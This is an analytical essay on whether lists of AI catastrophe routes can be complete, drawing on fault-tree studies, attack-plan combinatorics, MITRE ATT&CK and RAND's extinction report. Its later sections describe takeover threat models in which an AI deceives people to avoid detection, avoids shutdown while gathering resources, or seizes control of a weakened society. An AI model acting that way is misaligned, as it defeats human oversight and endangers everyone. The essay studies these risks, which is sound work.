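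One way to give a new theory a starting probability is to take it out of the catch-all's share. John Earman objected in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that later theories would then start with less and less. If the catch-all begins with 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth starts with about 0.0001, however good it is. A risk assessor who sets aside 1% for "other" and insists on fitting every new danger into it would have the same problem. It would be more sensible to admit that the 1% was a guess and revise it.

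In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford gave a historical reason to take the catch-all seriously. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence of the time about as well as the prevailing ones. Much of his case comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including those of Darwin, Galton and Weismann. If scientists often overlooked good alternatives in the past, they may well be overlooking some now.

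One reply to Stanford's argument is that many more scientists are now looking for alternatives. Another is that a theory is specific, so a rival is easy to miss, whereas a harm category such as "biological" is broad enough to cover many things its author never imagined. The argument is therefore more worrying for lists of detailed scenarios than for lists of broad categories, though this does not show that the broad categories are complete.

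Kaplan and Garrick avoid part of the problem, because a record with no unlisted accidents has a definite probability for any given rate of such accidents. This isn't true of other evidence, such as an AI system passing the tests for listed dangerous abilities. A system with an unlisted dangerous ability has no definite probability of passing those tests, because that depends on how closely its ability resembles the listed ones.

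### How people judge "other"

The probability of "other" can seldom be calculated, so someone usually has to estimate it. Psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly using fault trees, which are diagrams that start from one unwanted event at the top and work back through its possible causes. An "or" gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an "and" gate joins causes that must all occur. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces a tree for the release of radioactive waste from a salt mine. The waste might get out directly, for example through a volcano or a large meteorite, or groundwater might carry it out after an earth movement, accidental drilling or poor sealing of the mine shaft.

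If the causes under an "or" gate are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability of the event above them is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Leaving a cause out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so the total probability comes out too low. A fault tree includes only the failures that contribute to its top event, not everything that can go wrong with a system (Ericson 1999, course slides).

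In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". One group of college students saw the full tree. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. Every student divided 100 starting failures among the branches they saw. The experimenters warned every group that the major categories probably did not cover every possibility.

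Students who noticed what was missing from a pruned tree should have added the missing branches' share to "other". Slovic and colleagues report that the students added only a little of it. The last column of the table gives the share for "other" that would have matched the judgements of people who saw the full tree.

| Who judged | Branches missing | Share given to "other" | Share that would match the full tree |
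|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 29 students divided the failures almost exactly as if the missing branches did not exist. If those branches are removed from the full-tree answers and the rest is scaled up to 100%, the battery gets 43.2% and "other" gets 12.8%. The students gave the battery 43.2% and "other" 14.0%.

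In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. This result is more worrying for risk assessment because it concerns the total probability of failure, not only how people divide it among causes. It suggests that people who read a short list of dangers may think the overall danger is smaller than people who read a longer list do.

In the 1978 experiments, adding detail to the tree had little effect on people's judgements. But people judged a branch to be more important when the experimenters presented it as two separate branches.

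### Why "other" gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates of "other". The first is availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. A pruned tree does not remind people of the ignition system, so they think of few ignition faults. The second is ambiguity. The headings are loose enough that people can file a missing cause under a remaining branch, for example by counting a bad connection in the starting system as a battery problem. The third is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately examined the causes people came up with, to isolate the effect of availability.

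Ambiguity can't fully explain the error, because the total probability of a starting failure dropped in the second study of 1978. If people had only counted the missing causes under other headings, the total would not have dropped, and the error would be fairly harmless for risk lists. Credibility probably played some part, because the instructions told students that the chart showed the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting. Students who believed this had good reason to give "other" a small share.

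Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of descriptions of events and not of the events themselves. Each description A has a certain support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A and not B is true is then

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking a description into parts usually increases its support, even if the parts add up to the same event. In one experiment, people gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

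Unpacking a category does not always improve the estimate. The estimated share of deaths from unnatural causes also rose, from 32% to 53%, when people judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. The true share is well under a tenth, so the more detailed question made the estimate less accurate.

Support theory predicts that people will give "Other" too little weight compared with the named entries on a list, because its contents are the least spelled out. It also predicts that how a list divides the dangers will affect which of them look large. A list that splits biological danger into engineered pandemics and attacks on crops will probably make it look more important than a list with a single biological heading. Published AI lists vary a good deal in how many headings they have, and the numbers were mostly chosen for reasons unrelated to this effect.

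### From cars to risk assessors

Experiments that ask college students about cars are only distant evidence about how professional risk assessors judge AI. The best evidence about expertise in these experiments comes from the car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to missing branches as lay people, but the table shows a larger difference. Students who saw the full tree assigned 39 percentage points to the three branches that were missing from the pruned tree, and students who saw the pruned tree moved about 6 of these points, roughly a sixth, into "other". For mechanics the missing branches accounted for 38 points, and they moved about 15, roughly two-fifths. The exact proportions mean little with only 13 and 16 mechanics in the two groups, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*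 reports the same pattern. People who knew more about the subject still adjusted too little for the missing branches, but they were more accurate than people who knew less.

The "correct" share in these experiments comes from other participants' judgements, not from records of cars that failed to start. The results therefore show that people's judgements depend on the tree they see, which is a problem no matter whose estimates for batteries were more accurate.

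Mechanics see broken cars every week and find out what was wrong with them. Nobody has had this kind of feedback about AI catastrophes, so knowledge of AI may help less with estimating "other" than knowledge of cars did. On the other hand, AI risk assessors usually draw up their own lists and may remember what they decided to leave out. The experiments apply more directly to people such as company executives, officials and newspaper readers, who receive a finished list, much as the students received the pruned tree.

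Engineers have overlooked important branches of fault trees in their own field. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the cables controlling the different safety systems were not kept apart. Five systems look very safe in a fault tree that assumes each can only fail independently. Engineers had listed both fire and cooling system failure as hazards, but they had not connected the two.

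## Why concrete attack plans cannot all be listed

The engineers at Browns Ferry missed a combination of two hazards already on their list. An attack plan is also a combination, with a choice for every step of an attack chain. A fairly short list of choices can therefore produce a very large number of plans.

### A museum theft

Suppose that a thief wants to steal a painting from a museum. The attack chain has five steps: learn the museum's routine, get in, reach the painting, remove it and sell it. There are 6 ways to learn the routine, 8 ways in, 5 ways to reach the painting, 4 ways to remove it and 8 ways to sell it. That makes 31 options in all, which would fit on one page. The thief picks one option at each step, so the number of plans is

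6 × 8 × 5 × 4 × 8 = 7,680.

Writing these out at one a minute would take 128 hours.

Now suppose builders put up scaffolding, which gives thieves a ninth way in. Each new plan combines the scaffolding with one option from each of the other four steps, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 8 = 960 new plans. The scaffolding adds only one line to the list of options and none to the list of categories, because a theft that uses the scaffolding is still a theft.

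Because the options multiply, a few measures can also rule out many plans. If the museum uses three measures to block three of the four ways to remove the painting, it rules out 5,760 plans and leaves 6 × 8 × 5 × 1 × 8 = 1,920. But the risk has not necessarily fallen by three quarters, because a thief who knows about the measures will use the fourth way. The risk then falls only to the extent that the fourth way is harder, riskier or less familiar than the one the thief would otherwise have used.

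Even these 7,680 are not finished attack plans, since none of them specifies the people or the day. Choosing a day of the year multiplies the number by 365, to about 2.8 million, and adding the hour brings it to about 67 million. The total depends on how finely each choice is divided, and there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing.

### Categories combine in only a few ways

The possible combinations of harm categories could be written out in an afternoon, so they don't explain the large number of attack plans. One attack can fall under several categories, but five categories have only 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty combinations, including the five categories on their own. If the order matters, so that persuasion followed by hacking differs from hacking followed by persuasion, there are 325, as long as no category appears twice.

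The growth comes from the levels below the categories. If each of the five categories contained a single scenario with as many plans as the museum theft (7,680), there would be 38,400 plans in total. The categories form only ten pairs, but pairing plans from different categories would give about 590 million pairs.

### Attackers who adapt

Unlike the museum thief, who chose everything in advance, a real attacker can change the plan partway through. This increases the number of possible strategies far more than adding options does.

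Take a simpler attack with 4 possible actions at each of 5 steps. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 fixed sequences of actions. Now suppose that after each step the attacker sees one of two signals, such as whether a guard has changed route, and may respond to it. The attacker has one decision to make at the first step, two at the second (one for each signal), then four, eight and sixteen, depending on the signals so far. A full strategy gives an action for each of these 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points. The number of strategies is therefore

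4³¹ = 4,611,686,018,427,387,904,

or about 4.6 quintillion. At one a second, reading them all would take about ten times the age of the universe.

This number is easy to misread because a strategy includes responses to signals that never come. In any one attempt, the attacker takes five actions, which form one of the same 1,024 sequences as before. Adaptation lets the attacker choose the right sequence during the attempt, but it doesn't add any new actions.

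Suppose that one action always works at the first step. At each of the four later steps, the attacker sees one of two equally likely signals, and each signal means that a different one of the four actions will work. The best fixed sequence then succeeds in one attempt out of 16, because the attacker has to guess the signal correctly four times. An attacker who follows the signals succeeds every time. A museum that tested all 1,024 sequences would find that none worked more than about 6% of the time, and would badly underestimate the danger.

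### Large spaces and open spaces

The phrase "one of four actions at each of 31 decision points" completely describes 4.6 quintillion strategies. Likewise, the page of 31 museum options and the rule "choose one at each step" cover all 7,680 plans, although nobody has written the plans out. Because each set consists of known parts combined in known ways, a computer can search it and a defender can reason about the whole set at once.

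A space is open when new parts can appear. The scaffolding was not among the 31 options and could not have been computed from them. New chains can appear as well as new options. For example, a thief could take the painting from a lorry on its way to another museum, which requires no way into the building.

Whether the set of options is fixed or open depends partly on what the list-maker knows. Someone with perfect knowledge of the building, its surroundings and every tool ever to be invented might see all the ways in as one enormous fixed set. Nobody has such knowledge, so in practice a list can be complete only for what people have thought of so far. The number of plans makes it impractical to write them all out, but openness is a more serious obstacle because even a list of the parts can go out of date.

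### The growth of MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour, shows how quickly such a list grows. The catalogue is based on real attacks and groups techniques under tactics (attackers' goals). In 2020, MITRE added a third level of more specific sub-techniques.

The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics, according to ICANNWiki's *MITRE ATT&CK*. The latest version, from October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The table follows the part of the catalogue that covers organizations' computer networks. MITRE's notes don't give the number of tactics for April 2018, July 2020 or October 2023, so those three figures are inferred from the releases before and after.

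| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 9 | 96 | none |
| July 2016 | 10 | 121 | none |
| April 2018 | 11 | 219 | none |
| July 2020 | 12 | 156 | 272 |
| October 2020 | 14 | 177 | 348 |
| October 2023 | 14 | 201 | 424 |
| April 2025 | 14 | 211 | 468 |
| April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

Most of the growth is at the lower levels. Between October 2020 and October 2026, the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques rose by about a third, from 525 to 706, while the number of tactics rose from 14 to 15. Technique counts from before and after July 2020 are not comparable, because that month MITRE regrouped 266 techniques into 156 and moved much of the detail into new sub-techniques.

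The upper level changed too, though usually because MITRE widened the catalogue or redrew its headings. In October 2020 MITRE retired a separate catalogue of what attackers do before an intrusion and replaced it with two new tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. In April 2026 MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which raised the number of tactics to fifteen although attackers had not acquired a new goal.

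MITRE added the tactic called Impact to its catalogue in April 2019 to cover attacks on the integrity and availability of systems, such as those that corrupt data or make it unusable. NotPetya, one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history, had made its victims' data unusable in June 2017. For nearly two years, the catalogue had no tactic specifically for that last step of the attack. MITRE may have regarded destruction as outside its scope at the time, but a defender who took the existing tactics for a complete list of intruders' goals would have been wrong.

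Some of the growth at the lower levels is also relabelling. Many of the sub-techniques of July 2020 were old techniques under a new heading, or behaviour that MITRE had previously described inside a broader entry. In April 2025 MITRE merged two sub-techniques because they overlapped and people often confused them. MITRE added other entries because it began to cover more kinds of equipment. But some of the new entries could hardly have been on the list in 2015. The October 2026 release added techniques that involve AI, along with a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, apparently the same attack that The Straits Times described.

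If the space were merely large, new entries would eventually run out. Net additions to the catalogue fell from 35 in the year to October 2025 to 15 in the following year, judging by MITRE's counts for 2024, 2025 and the latest release. But one slow year is weak evidence that the catalogue is nearly finished, particularly because merging entries lowers the net figure.

The catalogue also records attackers' software and campaigns, which are more specific than techniques and have grown faster in number. From MITRE's October 2023 release to the latest one, techniques and sub-techniques each rose by about 13%, while pieces of software rose from 648 to 842, or 30%, and campaigns from 23 to 57. Part of the rise in campaigns is probably due to MITRE adding older ones, since its October 2021 counts did not include campaigns. A list of past campaigns also grows with each attack added, even an unoriginal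 one, whereas a new technique has to differ in some way from those already listed.

### When two plans are the same problem

A defender faces fewer than 7,680 different problems, partly because many of the plans will be infeasible. A plan fails if any one of its steps is beyond the thief. Suppose the thief can manage 3 of the 6 ways to learn the routine, 4 of the 8 ways in, 2 of the 5 ways to reach the painting, 2 of the 4 ways to remove it and 4 of the 8 ways to sell it. That is about half the options at each step, but it leaves only 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 192 plans, or one in 40.

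If help from an AI system, for instance, brought the remaining options within the thief's reach, the choices at each step would roughly double and the number of feasible plans would be multiplied by 40. Infeasible plans are therefore safe to ignore only for a particular attacker at a particular time.

Many of the feasible plans also differ in ways that don't matter to the defender. Two plans are equivalent for a given defence if it has the same chance of stopping each. For example, blocking three of the four ways to remove the painting sorts the museum's 7,680 plans into two classes, 5,760 that the defence always stops and 1,920 that it never stops. How the thief learned the museum's routine doesn't affect which class a plan falls into.

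Plans that are equivalent for one defence may not be equivalent for another. For example, a better lock on the staff entrance would stop some plans but not others, even if the measures against removal affect them all in the same way. With several defences, two plans are equivalent overall if they are equivalent for each defence. Ten defences that each either stop a plan or don't can sort plans into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, whether there are thousands of plans or quintillions. Dwivedi's choice of features for cyberattacks follows the same idea.

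Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar point about harms. Bales rejects dividing the harm from disinformation by the day it is spread, such as Monday or Tuesday, as neither natural nor useful. Changing the day of an attack would likewise create a new plan, but the defender would face the same problem unless the defences were weaker on the new day.

Any ninth way into the museum adds 960 plans, so the number of new plans doesn't show how much it matters. That depends on the defences. If it is another door with the same lock and alarm as the others, it adds no new problem. If the scaffolding leads to a skylight without an alarm, it adds one important new problem.

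Defenders can also get the classes wrong, particularly when two choices interact in a way nobody expected. They can check for such interactions without testing every plan. The 31 museum options form 378 pairs of options from different steps, and 64 well-chosen plans are enough to include every pair at least once. (At least 64 are needed because 8 ways in and 8 ways to sell make 64 pairs, and each plan includes only one of them.) Unexpected interactions among three or more choices would take more plans to find, and the check would miss any that involve an option nobody has listed.

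Plans that a defence stops equally well can still differ in how much damage they would do. A lock may work equally well against a thief who wants one painting and one who wants to burn the building down. A list for judging risk therefore has to separate plans by their consequences as well as by the defences that stop them.

### Harm without a plan

All these counts assume that somebody, or some AI system, is carrying out a plan. Bales describes a way that AI could lead to catastrophe without one. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and Bales's polycrisis threat model consists of three claims:

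- AI will cause several different harms.
- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The harms Bales discusses are cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. These seven make 21 pairs, and Bales gives a few examples of how pairs might interact, such as cyberattacks making it harder to keep knowledge about weapons secret. But Bales relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some harms could weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and weaken the state. Frequent attacks could use up money and attention, much as Covid at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich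 people who can buy protection might see less reason to act, and disinformation could make it harder for everyone else to agree on what to do.

Bales suggests three ways this could end in catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme and lasting power. Competition could push people to hand most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or pursue poor measures of human welfare. Power-seeking AI systems could find it easier to take over a society that is already divided and weak.

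A cyberattack or the release of a weapon might happen along the way, and those events would have attack plans, but the harms can add up without anyone planning it. The museum could also lose its painting this way, if the roof leaked after a budget cut and the person who would have noticed had left and not been replaced. Even a complete list of possible thefts would not include that loss.

A developer might examine each of the seven harms and correctly conclude that none is likely to cause a catastrophe on its own. In the sum from the first section, r is the probability of catastrophe by a missing route. The chance that the harms cause a catastrophe together would still be part of r, even though all seven are on the list. It would leave r only if the list also had an entry for the interaction.

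Bales argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study. The paper does not estimate how strong the interactions would be, and it deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. Bales acknowledges that some interactions could reduce harm, for example if dramatic accidents led to careful regulation that also prevented other harms. The argument also assumes that, over the coming decades, no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and AI agents do not pursue goals without limit. It is therefore a good reason to include interacting harms in a list of threat scenarios, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

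## Arguments that move from one level to another

People arguing about AI catastrophe often start from a fact about one level of description and end with a claim about another. Three such arguments are common. People use the coverage argument to conclude that society can guard every route to catastrophe, the futility argument to conclude that guarding is pointless, and the demand for a plan to conclude that the danger isn't real. Each leaves out a premise that is true in some situations and false in others.

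### The coverage argument

The coverage argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every AI catastrophe must use one of a few mechanisms, such as a pathogen, a poison, a nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or persuasion.
2. Developers and governments can test for each of these mechanisms and guard against it.
3. Therefore they can cover every route to catastrophe.

The first premise might be false, because the list could be missing a mechanism. Adding an "other" entry wouldn't make the argument work, because nobody can write a test for "other".

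Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because "covering" a plan means having a heading for it in the first premise but stopping it in the conclusion. A police force with a burglary squad has a heading for every burglary in the city, but it doesn't stop them all.

The missing premise is that what holds for the cases people have tested or guarded against also holds for every other plan under the same heading. This is true of a defence that blocks a step every plan under the heading must include. If every plan of some kind needed the same rare material, strict control of that material would stop even the plans nobody had thought of. The premise also holds for a capability evaluation if the testers chose the easiest plan under the heading, since a model that can't help with the easiest plan probably can't help with harder ones. But the testers would need to know which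 plan is easiest, and that can differ between attackers.

The premise is false when the plans under a heading have little in common. "Cyber" includes stealing a password and shutting down a power grid, and a good defence against one may do nothing against the other. The premise can also fail when attackers look for gaps. If a defence stops all of 50 plans picked at random from a heading, an analyst can be 95% confident that it would stop at least 94% of the plans under that heading. An attacker who searches for gaps may still find a plan that it would not stop.

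Biology is probably the best case for the coverage argument. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a report by RAND, a US research organization, sets out nine strategies against a range of actors who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon. It calls the risk potentially catastrophic yet manageable, provided that governments, scientists, public health agencies and technology companies develop the right safeguards. Biological attack plans differ in many ways, but to kill millions of people most of them would need a disease that spreads from person to person, so early detection of outbreaks helps against nearly all of them.

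Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more careful about what a safeguard achieves. They divide a catastrophe into transitions, from an initial failure through its spread to the loss of any chance of recovery, and argue that each transition needs its own evidence. Blocking an essential transition reduces the risk from that pathway, but an analyst has to examine the alternative pathways, and the weaknesses that several pathways share, before claiming anything about the overall risk. For example, the same institutions may be responsible for both preventing a disaster and recovering from it, so one failure could remove two barriers that seem separate.

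A safeguard against one category of harm can also increase the risk of another. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to the most capable models to governments or trusted parties. This might reduce misuse, but it could also concentrate power, which would be a reason to distribute AI more widely. A developer with a good safeguard for every category would still have to check that the safeguards work together.

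### The futility argument

The futility argument starts from the attack plans instead of the categories:

1. The possible attack plans are endless.
2. Nobody can list, test or defend against an endless number of plans one by one.
3. Therefore lists, tests and defences are futile.

Both premises are true for practical purposes, as the museum theft showed. But the argument also needs an unstated premise, that protection has to work plan by plan. Seat belts are a counterexample. There are endless possible car crashes too, but the same belt helps whether the car hits a lamp post or a lorry, and its designers didn't need a list of every possible crash.

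The missing premise is nearly true when every plan uses a different weakness and fixing one weakness leaves the rest open. Software flaws are partly like this, since an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders haven't found. Disproving a false rumour also does little to prevent the next one. But even in these cases, some protection doesn't depend on the plan. An offline copy of a company's data is useful whichever flaw an intruder exploited.

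The number of plans also doesn't measure the amount of risk, though the two are easy to confuse. Listing the plans for stealing the museum's painting separately by day and hour adds millions of plans without adding any thieves. The total probability that somebody steals the painting is divided among all the plans, and it could be one in ten or one in a million however many plans there are.

The futility argument is right that a defence built only from a list of past plans will miss new ones. A defence based on a shared step can also fail, if somebody finds a plan that avoids it. That is a reason to keep checking whether the step is still shared, and perhaps to have more than one defence, but not to go without any.

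Some people believe defence is futile because they expect AI systems to become capable enough to get around any safeguard. This argument depends on the attacker's ability rather than the number of possible plans, so it would be just as strong if there were only three.

### The demand for a plan

People who doubt that AI could destroy humanity often ask how, exactly, it would do so. After hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, DeepLearning.AI, an education company, published a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* The letter expressed respect for some of the signatories and asked for a conversation about the realistic risks. The stronger version of this demand is an argument:

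1. If a danger is real, people who believe in it can describe a concrete plan by which it would happen.
2. Nobody has described a convincing plan by which AI would destroy humanity.
3. Therefore the danger isn't real.

Asking for a mechanism is a good habit, because many vague fears turn out to be unfounded. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse should usually be able to say which part will fail. A described mechanism also gives other people something to check and perhaps fix. But dismissing an outcome because no one has described a mechanism assumes that a concrete plan is the only good evidence for it.

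In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that smarter AIs will be harder to predict in detail, but that it will be easier to predict that they reach whatever result they are steering towards. Their example is the chess program Stockfish 17. To predict its moves, you would have to be at least as good at chess as it is, but anyone can predict that it will beat them.

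A person can be confident about the result of a game without being confident about any of the moves that produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess determine what follows from every possible sequence of moves, but no player can work out all of these consequences. A better player knows more of them, so a surprising move by a better player is a reason for the opponent to expect to lose, even if the move looks like a mistake.

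Chess players already make predictions of this kind. The standard rating system, Elo, predicts the weaker player's average score from the gap D between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

With a gap of 800 points, the weaker player should score about 1 point in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. The formula contains no information about moves.

### Objections to the chess analogy

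One objection to the chess analogy is that a large enough handicap reverses the result. If Stockfish starts without its queen, a competent human player can beat it. An AI system in conflict with humanity might start with a much worse handicap, because humans control the armies, the factories, and the computers and electricity that the system needs. The analogy therefore needs a premise about the starting position as well as one about skill.

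Defenders of the analogy reply that the real world gives the cleverer side more opportunities than a chessboard does, because it has hidden information, new technology and shifting loyalties. An AI system might also think much faster than people and know far more than any one of them. These advantages have limits, since thinking quickly doesn't help much against a missile already on its way to the data centre. Playing many games of chess could show how much skill makes up for a missing queen, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for a conflict between humans and AI.

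Another objection is that people know Stockfish will win because it has won many games. An Elo rating is calculated from past results, and there are no past wars between humans and a more capable AI. One reply is to ask what would count as proof, short of the catastrophe itself. This is a fair question, but asking it doesn't provide the missing evidence. A better reply is that predictions can also rest on theory, as when an engineer predicts that a new type of bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried.

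The case for AI then depends on how good the theory is. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues that an AI system able to do science and engineering would have many advantages over humans, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them could be enough for it to quickly outperform people. But some objections would weaken several of these advantages at once. For example, if progress in a field depends on slow physical experiments, faster thinking and better mathematics would both help less.

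Rob Bensinger, commenting on Soares's 2022 post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, uses the board game Go as evidence. About a year passed between the first time an AI defeated a professional player and the last time a professional beat the best AI. AlphaGo Zero then surpassed some 2,500 years of human study after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger calls this a strong hint, though not proof, that science would go the same way. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of practice games without touching anything in the physical world, whereas it can't practice war or engineering that way.

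The analogy also leaves out the AI system's goal. A chess program's goal is known to be winning the game, but a very capable AI system achieving its goal is bad for humans only if the result is bad for them. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that gaining more control might help an AI system achieve many different objectives, but that this doesn't mean every capable system must seek power or resist being stopped.

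Chess players who expect to lose to Stockfish can also predict that it won't make obvious blunders and will take advantage of their mistakes. Someone who expects to lose to an AI system should likewise be able to say something general about how, for example that the system would probably gather resources and avoid being shut down before it did anything openly hostile. Such a prediction is roughly at the level of an attack chain.

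The chess analogy therefore shows that it can be reasonable to predict an outcome without giving a plan, which is enough to refute the strong form of the demand for one. It doesn't show that the prediction about AI is well founded. Sceptics have shown that nobody has the kind of evidence about AI that makes chess predictions reliable, but this doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely. Published estimates reflect the lack of evidence. According to Axios, Elon Musk has put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put it at between 10% and 20%. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says that any such number is a wild guess.

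*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses a historical comparison. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. This shows that people can be in danger from something they could not have described, but not how often that happens, because people in earlier centuries also feared many things that weren't real. They also had direct evidence of epidemics, even though they didn't know what caused them.

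How much an attack plan matters also depends on the proposed remedy. According to Chin, people concerned about sudden loss of control usually focus on preventing superintelligence or ensuring it shares human preferences. If the remedy is never to build such a system, nobody needs to know whether it would have used drones or pathogens. But a government deciding whether to spend money on power stations or hospitals needs some idea of how the harm would occur.

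It is reasonable to ask for a threat scenario or an attack chain in which every step looks possible, but a full attack plan is too much to ask for. In 2016, someone could have given a good reason to expect destructive cyberattacks on Ukraine, because the group later charged over NotPetya had already attacked the country's power grid. It would have been silly to dismiss that warning because it didn't name the tax software through which NotPetya later spread.

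### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines how AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a global disaster with survivors.

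The team examined three cases:

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. AI would have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report could not determine whether extinction was likely in this case, but could not rule it out.
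- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. The report called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

The team also found that in all three cases AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

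The three cases give the hypothesis little support. The hypothesis is that no scenario works, so one good counterexample would refute it, but any number of failed attempts would leave other scenarios to try. In one case the team could not rule out the risk, and in another the threat was real but the role of AI was unclear. The word "conclusively" also sets a demanding standard. A scenario with a 30% chance of killing everyone would not be conclusive, but most people would want to know about it.

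In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory criticizes the report for giving no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to these three methods. The Sociable quotes a passage in which RAND acknowledges part of the problem, saying that a capable adversary might combine several methods and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. If the methods can work together, showing that none of them alone would kill everyone does not rule out that all three together could.

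The Observatory also argues that an AI system wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of its population of about 9 million. That figure understates what the conquest took, because it leaves out the people killed in the earlier fighting, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country. But conquerors usually gain control long before they have killed most of the population. An AI system that had control could then cause extinction slowly, by any means, if that was its aim.

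This matters for RAND's four requirements. Some sceptics argue that AI depends on human infrastructure and would stop working if civilization collapsed, so some humans would survive. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out this argument step by step, including the premise that superintelligence will arrive before AI can maintain itself. The argument works well against a sudden attack that destroys the economy, but it is weaker against an AI system that takes control while the economy keeps running, because people would keep maintaining the system until it no longer needed them.

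The requirement of an extinction objective is also doubtful, since nobody sets out to exterminate humanity in Critch and Tsimerman's example of machines taking over the farmland. Denying AI any one of RAND's four requirements would stop every plan that needs all four, which could have supplied the premise that the coverage argument lacks. But RAND derived the requirements from three cases, and they may not apply to a fourth case.

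Vermeer's recommendations don't depend much on the scenarios. He suggests reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. He rejects shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. The first three measures would help whether the attacker was a person or an AI system, whatever the rest of the plan.

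### Longer stories and more stories

Adding a detail to a story never makes it more probable, and adding another route never makes the total probability of catastrophe lower. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A or B) ≥ P(A).

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a risk model conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions to occur together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. It gives the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI as an example of a conjunctive model.

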